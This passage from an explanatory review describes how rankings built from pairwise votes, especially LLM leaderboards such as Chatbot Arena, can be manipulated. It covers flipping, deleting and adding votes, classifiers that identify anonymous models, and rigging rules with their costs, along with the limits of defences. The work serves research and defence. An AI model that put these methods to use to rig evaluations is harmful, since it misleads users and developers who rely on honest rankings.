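*Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who acts while comparisons are still arriving, because past results, such as the score of a finished football match, can't be changed. The attacker sees only some of the past comparisons and none of the future ones, and can insert false comparisons but not alter or delete real ones.

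At each turn, the attacker estimates the scores from the comparisons seen so far, allowing for those it has missed. It then inserts the comparisons that best separate the ranking it wants from the other rankings the data could still support. In practice, it concentrates on the rivals that prevent the ranking it wants. In a simulation where the attacker promoted the third of ten items, most of the visible effort went into false wins over the first and second.

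| Data | Honest comparisons | Turns | False comparisons per turn | Most the attacker could insert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 10 items | 744 | 75 | 5 | 375 |
| Ages | 8,017 | about 400 | 10 | about 4,000 |
| Election | 652,817 | about 6,500 | 5 | about 33,000 |

The attacker's chosen item came first in every test on the real data, against both HodgeRank and RankCentrality. In the election data, the whole list matched the attacker's target. However, the attacker could insert one false comparison for every two honest ones in the first two experiments. The election experiment is better evidence that a small attack can succeed, because the ratio there was about one for every 20.

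Ma and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones, including two called "Greedy" and "Random" that differ from the attacks of Di and colleagues. Their "Greedy" method inserts wins for the promoted item against all the others equally, so it is an additive version of the misleading attack. In the election data, it could lift the second- or third-placed candidate to the top of HodgeRank's list but not the fourth, because the added wins over weak rivals mostly did little to help.

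The simulation also shows why tau should be reported with a second measure. The attacker's target differed from the original list in only 4 of 45 pairs, so an attacker who did nothing would have a tau of 0.82 with the target. The "Random" method averaged 0.77 without raising the promoted item at all.

### Deleting, adding and flipping votes

Leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes are now the most studied target. On Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena, visitors ask their own questions and vote between two models' answers before learning which models wrote them.

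An attacker can flip, delete or add these votes. A flip changes the margin between two models by twice as much as a deletion or an addition, because it is equivalent to deleting the recorded result and adding the opposite one. If one model leads another by 7 wins to 3, an attacker can produce a tie by flipping two of the leader's wins, deleting four of them or adding four losses.

Deleting a vote removes only its prediction error from the likelihood equation, so deleting a more surprising result has a larger effect. Deleting a result that had a 5% chance under the fitted scores has almost as much effect as flipping it, while deleting one that had a 95% chance changes very little.

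Huang and colleagues, who changed the Chatbot Arena leader by deleting two votes, ran the same test on other datasets. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) compared all three kinds of change. Both teams estimated each vote's influence, changed the most influential votes, and then refitted the scores to confirm that the leader had changed.

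| Votes | Number of votes | Deletions, Huang and colleagues | Deletions, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Flips | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | None found |

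Flips were the most efficient change in every dataset that Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested. Their searches are approximate, so the figures show how many changes are enough, but fewer might also work. Huang and colleagues found much smaller deletion sets for Chatbot Arena and WebDev Arena, which suggests that some of the figures are higher than necessary, unless the two teams fitted the scores differently. "None found" means that the search failed with additions of up to 5% of the votes, not that such additions can't work. If 12 flips can change the leader of WebDev Arena, a few hundred well-chosen false votes probably can too.

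These experiments don't follow any of the four rules. The misleading attack is the closest, because the changes promote a runner-up, but here the attacker sees the whole dataset and picks the most influential votes.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to measure damage to the full ranking. Flips chosen by influence lowered tau fastest, while up to 30 random changes barely moved it. Random errors matter more in larger numbers. Huang and colleagues describe a test by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of the votes with coin tosses moved two models by up to five places. A coin toss changes a vote half the time, so this is the random attack with p = 0.05.

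### Why some positions are fragile

A model's position is fragile when its score is close to its neighbour's or when it has few informative comparisons. Chatbot Arena reports scores on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A model with a 3-point lead wins 50.4% of direct comparisons, and the gap in the underlying Bradley-Terry scores is only 0.017.

Suppose the second-placed model has taken part in N comparisons with evenly matched opponents whose scores stay fixed. Each comparison then contributes ¼ to the information about the model's score, so flipping one loss to a win raises the score by about 4/N. Closing the 3-point gap takes about 43 flips if N is 10,000 and about five if N is 1,000.

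A model's leaderboard position is more fragile than its vote count suggests when many of its comparisons are lopsided, because those comparisons carry little information. A leaderboard that pairs a strong model mostly with weak ones needs many more votes to estimate the strong model's score precisely. A rare loss to a weak model also has a large effect, as with the two votes that Huang and colleagues deleted. An AI judge rated both votes as unlike what a typical user would prefer.

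A shortage of votes alone doesn't explain the change of leader, because the model that gained first place had taken part in more comparisons than any other. MT-Bench has far fewer votes than the Chatbot Arena data but only six models, so each model averages about 1,100 comparisons, compared with about 1,800 in Chatbot Arena. Yet changing the leader on MT-Bench took 92 deletions, 46 times as many as in Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's expert judges and carefully designed questions help to separate the models.

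Confidence intervals give readers some protection. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which counted a change of order only if the new leader's whole confidence interval lay above the other model's. Changing the order under this test took 13 times as many vote changes on average, but in several datasets changing fewer than 5% of the votes was still enough.

### Promoting a model by voting

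An outsider can only add votes on pairs that the site picks, without seeing the models' names, and can't search the database for the best votes to flip. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how an attacker could still identify a target model. The attacker sends each model the same questions many times in advance and trains a simple classifier on the words in the answers. With well-chosen questions, the classifier recognised a target model more than 95% of the time. The attacker then votes for the target whenever it appears and otherwise doesn't vote.

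This is the misleading attack with added votes. The researchers simulated it on past Chatbot Arena votes, assuming 95% accuracy.

| Change in place | False votes | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Third to first | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |

The last row shows a demotion, in which the attacker votes against the target. In every row, the attacker asks more than 60 questions for each vote, because the target seldom appears. These figures are a better guide to how much effort an outsider needs than the two or three changes that are enough for someone with access to the stored votes.

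Votes on pairs that don't include the target model can also help it. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker identifies both models in a pair and casts whichever vote would most improve the target's score relative to the model ranked just above it. If that higher-ranked model appears with a third one, for example, the attacker can vote for the third. Because the site fits all the scores together, even a vote between two less relevant models can shift the target's position slightly.

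The simulation used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. When the attacker knew the models' names and added 20,000 votes, the attack raised the target by about 10 places on average, compared with about 4 for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared. The target still rose 5 or 6 places when the site never showed it. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where a classifier had to guess the names, the average gain was 3 to 5 places.

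In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found a rule that needs no calculation, in which the attacker votes for the target if it is in the pair and otherwise votes for the worse model. The first part of the rule matches the misleading attack and the second part matches the targeted attack, though here too the attacker adds votes instead of flipping them.

They tested the rule on more than 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models, with up to 10,000 false votes. It raised models by up to 15 places and could bring 15 different models into the top five. Recalculating the scores before every vote, as Min and colleagues did, raised models by up to 20 places but brought only eight into the top five. Gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 false votes. The false votes could make up nearly a tenth of this dataset, so the gains would be smaller on a leaderboard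 with millions of votes.

An attacker may not need to recognise every model. The simulation in *InterPol* (2026), based on about 140,000 votes, uses detectors for only four models: the target and the top three on the leaderboard.

### Countermeasures and their limits

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that its team told Chatbot Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with the site's developers on defences. The site already discarded votes when an answer revealed a model's name, limited how often people could use it, blocked bots and looked for malicious users. It then began adding reCAPTCHA tests and logins. Chatbot Arena said in a note in the paper that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, since a careful attacker's votes can look like honest opinions.

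Usage limits slow the attack. If each account could ask 100 questions a day, one account would need 450 days to move a model from second to first. With 100 accounts, it would take less than five days, so the protection depends on how hard it is to create accounts.

Min and colleagues tested three ways of catching false votes:

- Suspending accounts that repeat the same choice many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who always abstained when the target was absent. An attacker who votes at random on those pairs avoids this check.
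- A statistical test for unusual voters caught some attacks. When the attacker cast about 20% of its votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its gain.
- Discarding votes against a clear favourite still left the attacker with a gain of 6 or 7 places, even when the site discarded every vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning.

The third defence also harms an honest ranking. If model A truly beats model B 75% of the time, the site would discard all of A's losses to B and keep all of A's wins, making the score gap look much larger than it is.

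Another approach is to make the ranking less fragile by improving the data. Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are, removing uninformative questions and sending specialist questions to people who can judge the answers. This would widen the gaps between models that really differ, but it can't separate models that are equally good.

Screening votes can't stop every kind of manipulation, because some methods need no false votes. Fleisig and colleagues moved a model from 19th place to 4th by adding ten copies of another model to the leaderboard. The best model to copy is one that the promoted model usually beats but its rivals don't. They also raised models by asking questions only in a language the promoted model handled well, without changing any votes. Combined with false votes, these methods raised a model by up to 45 places.
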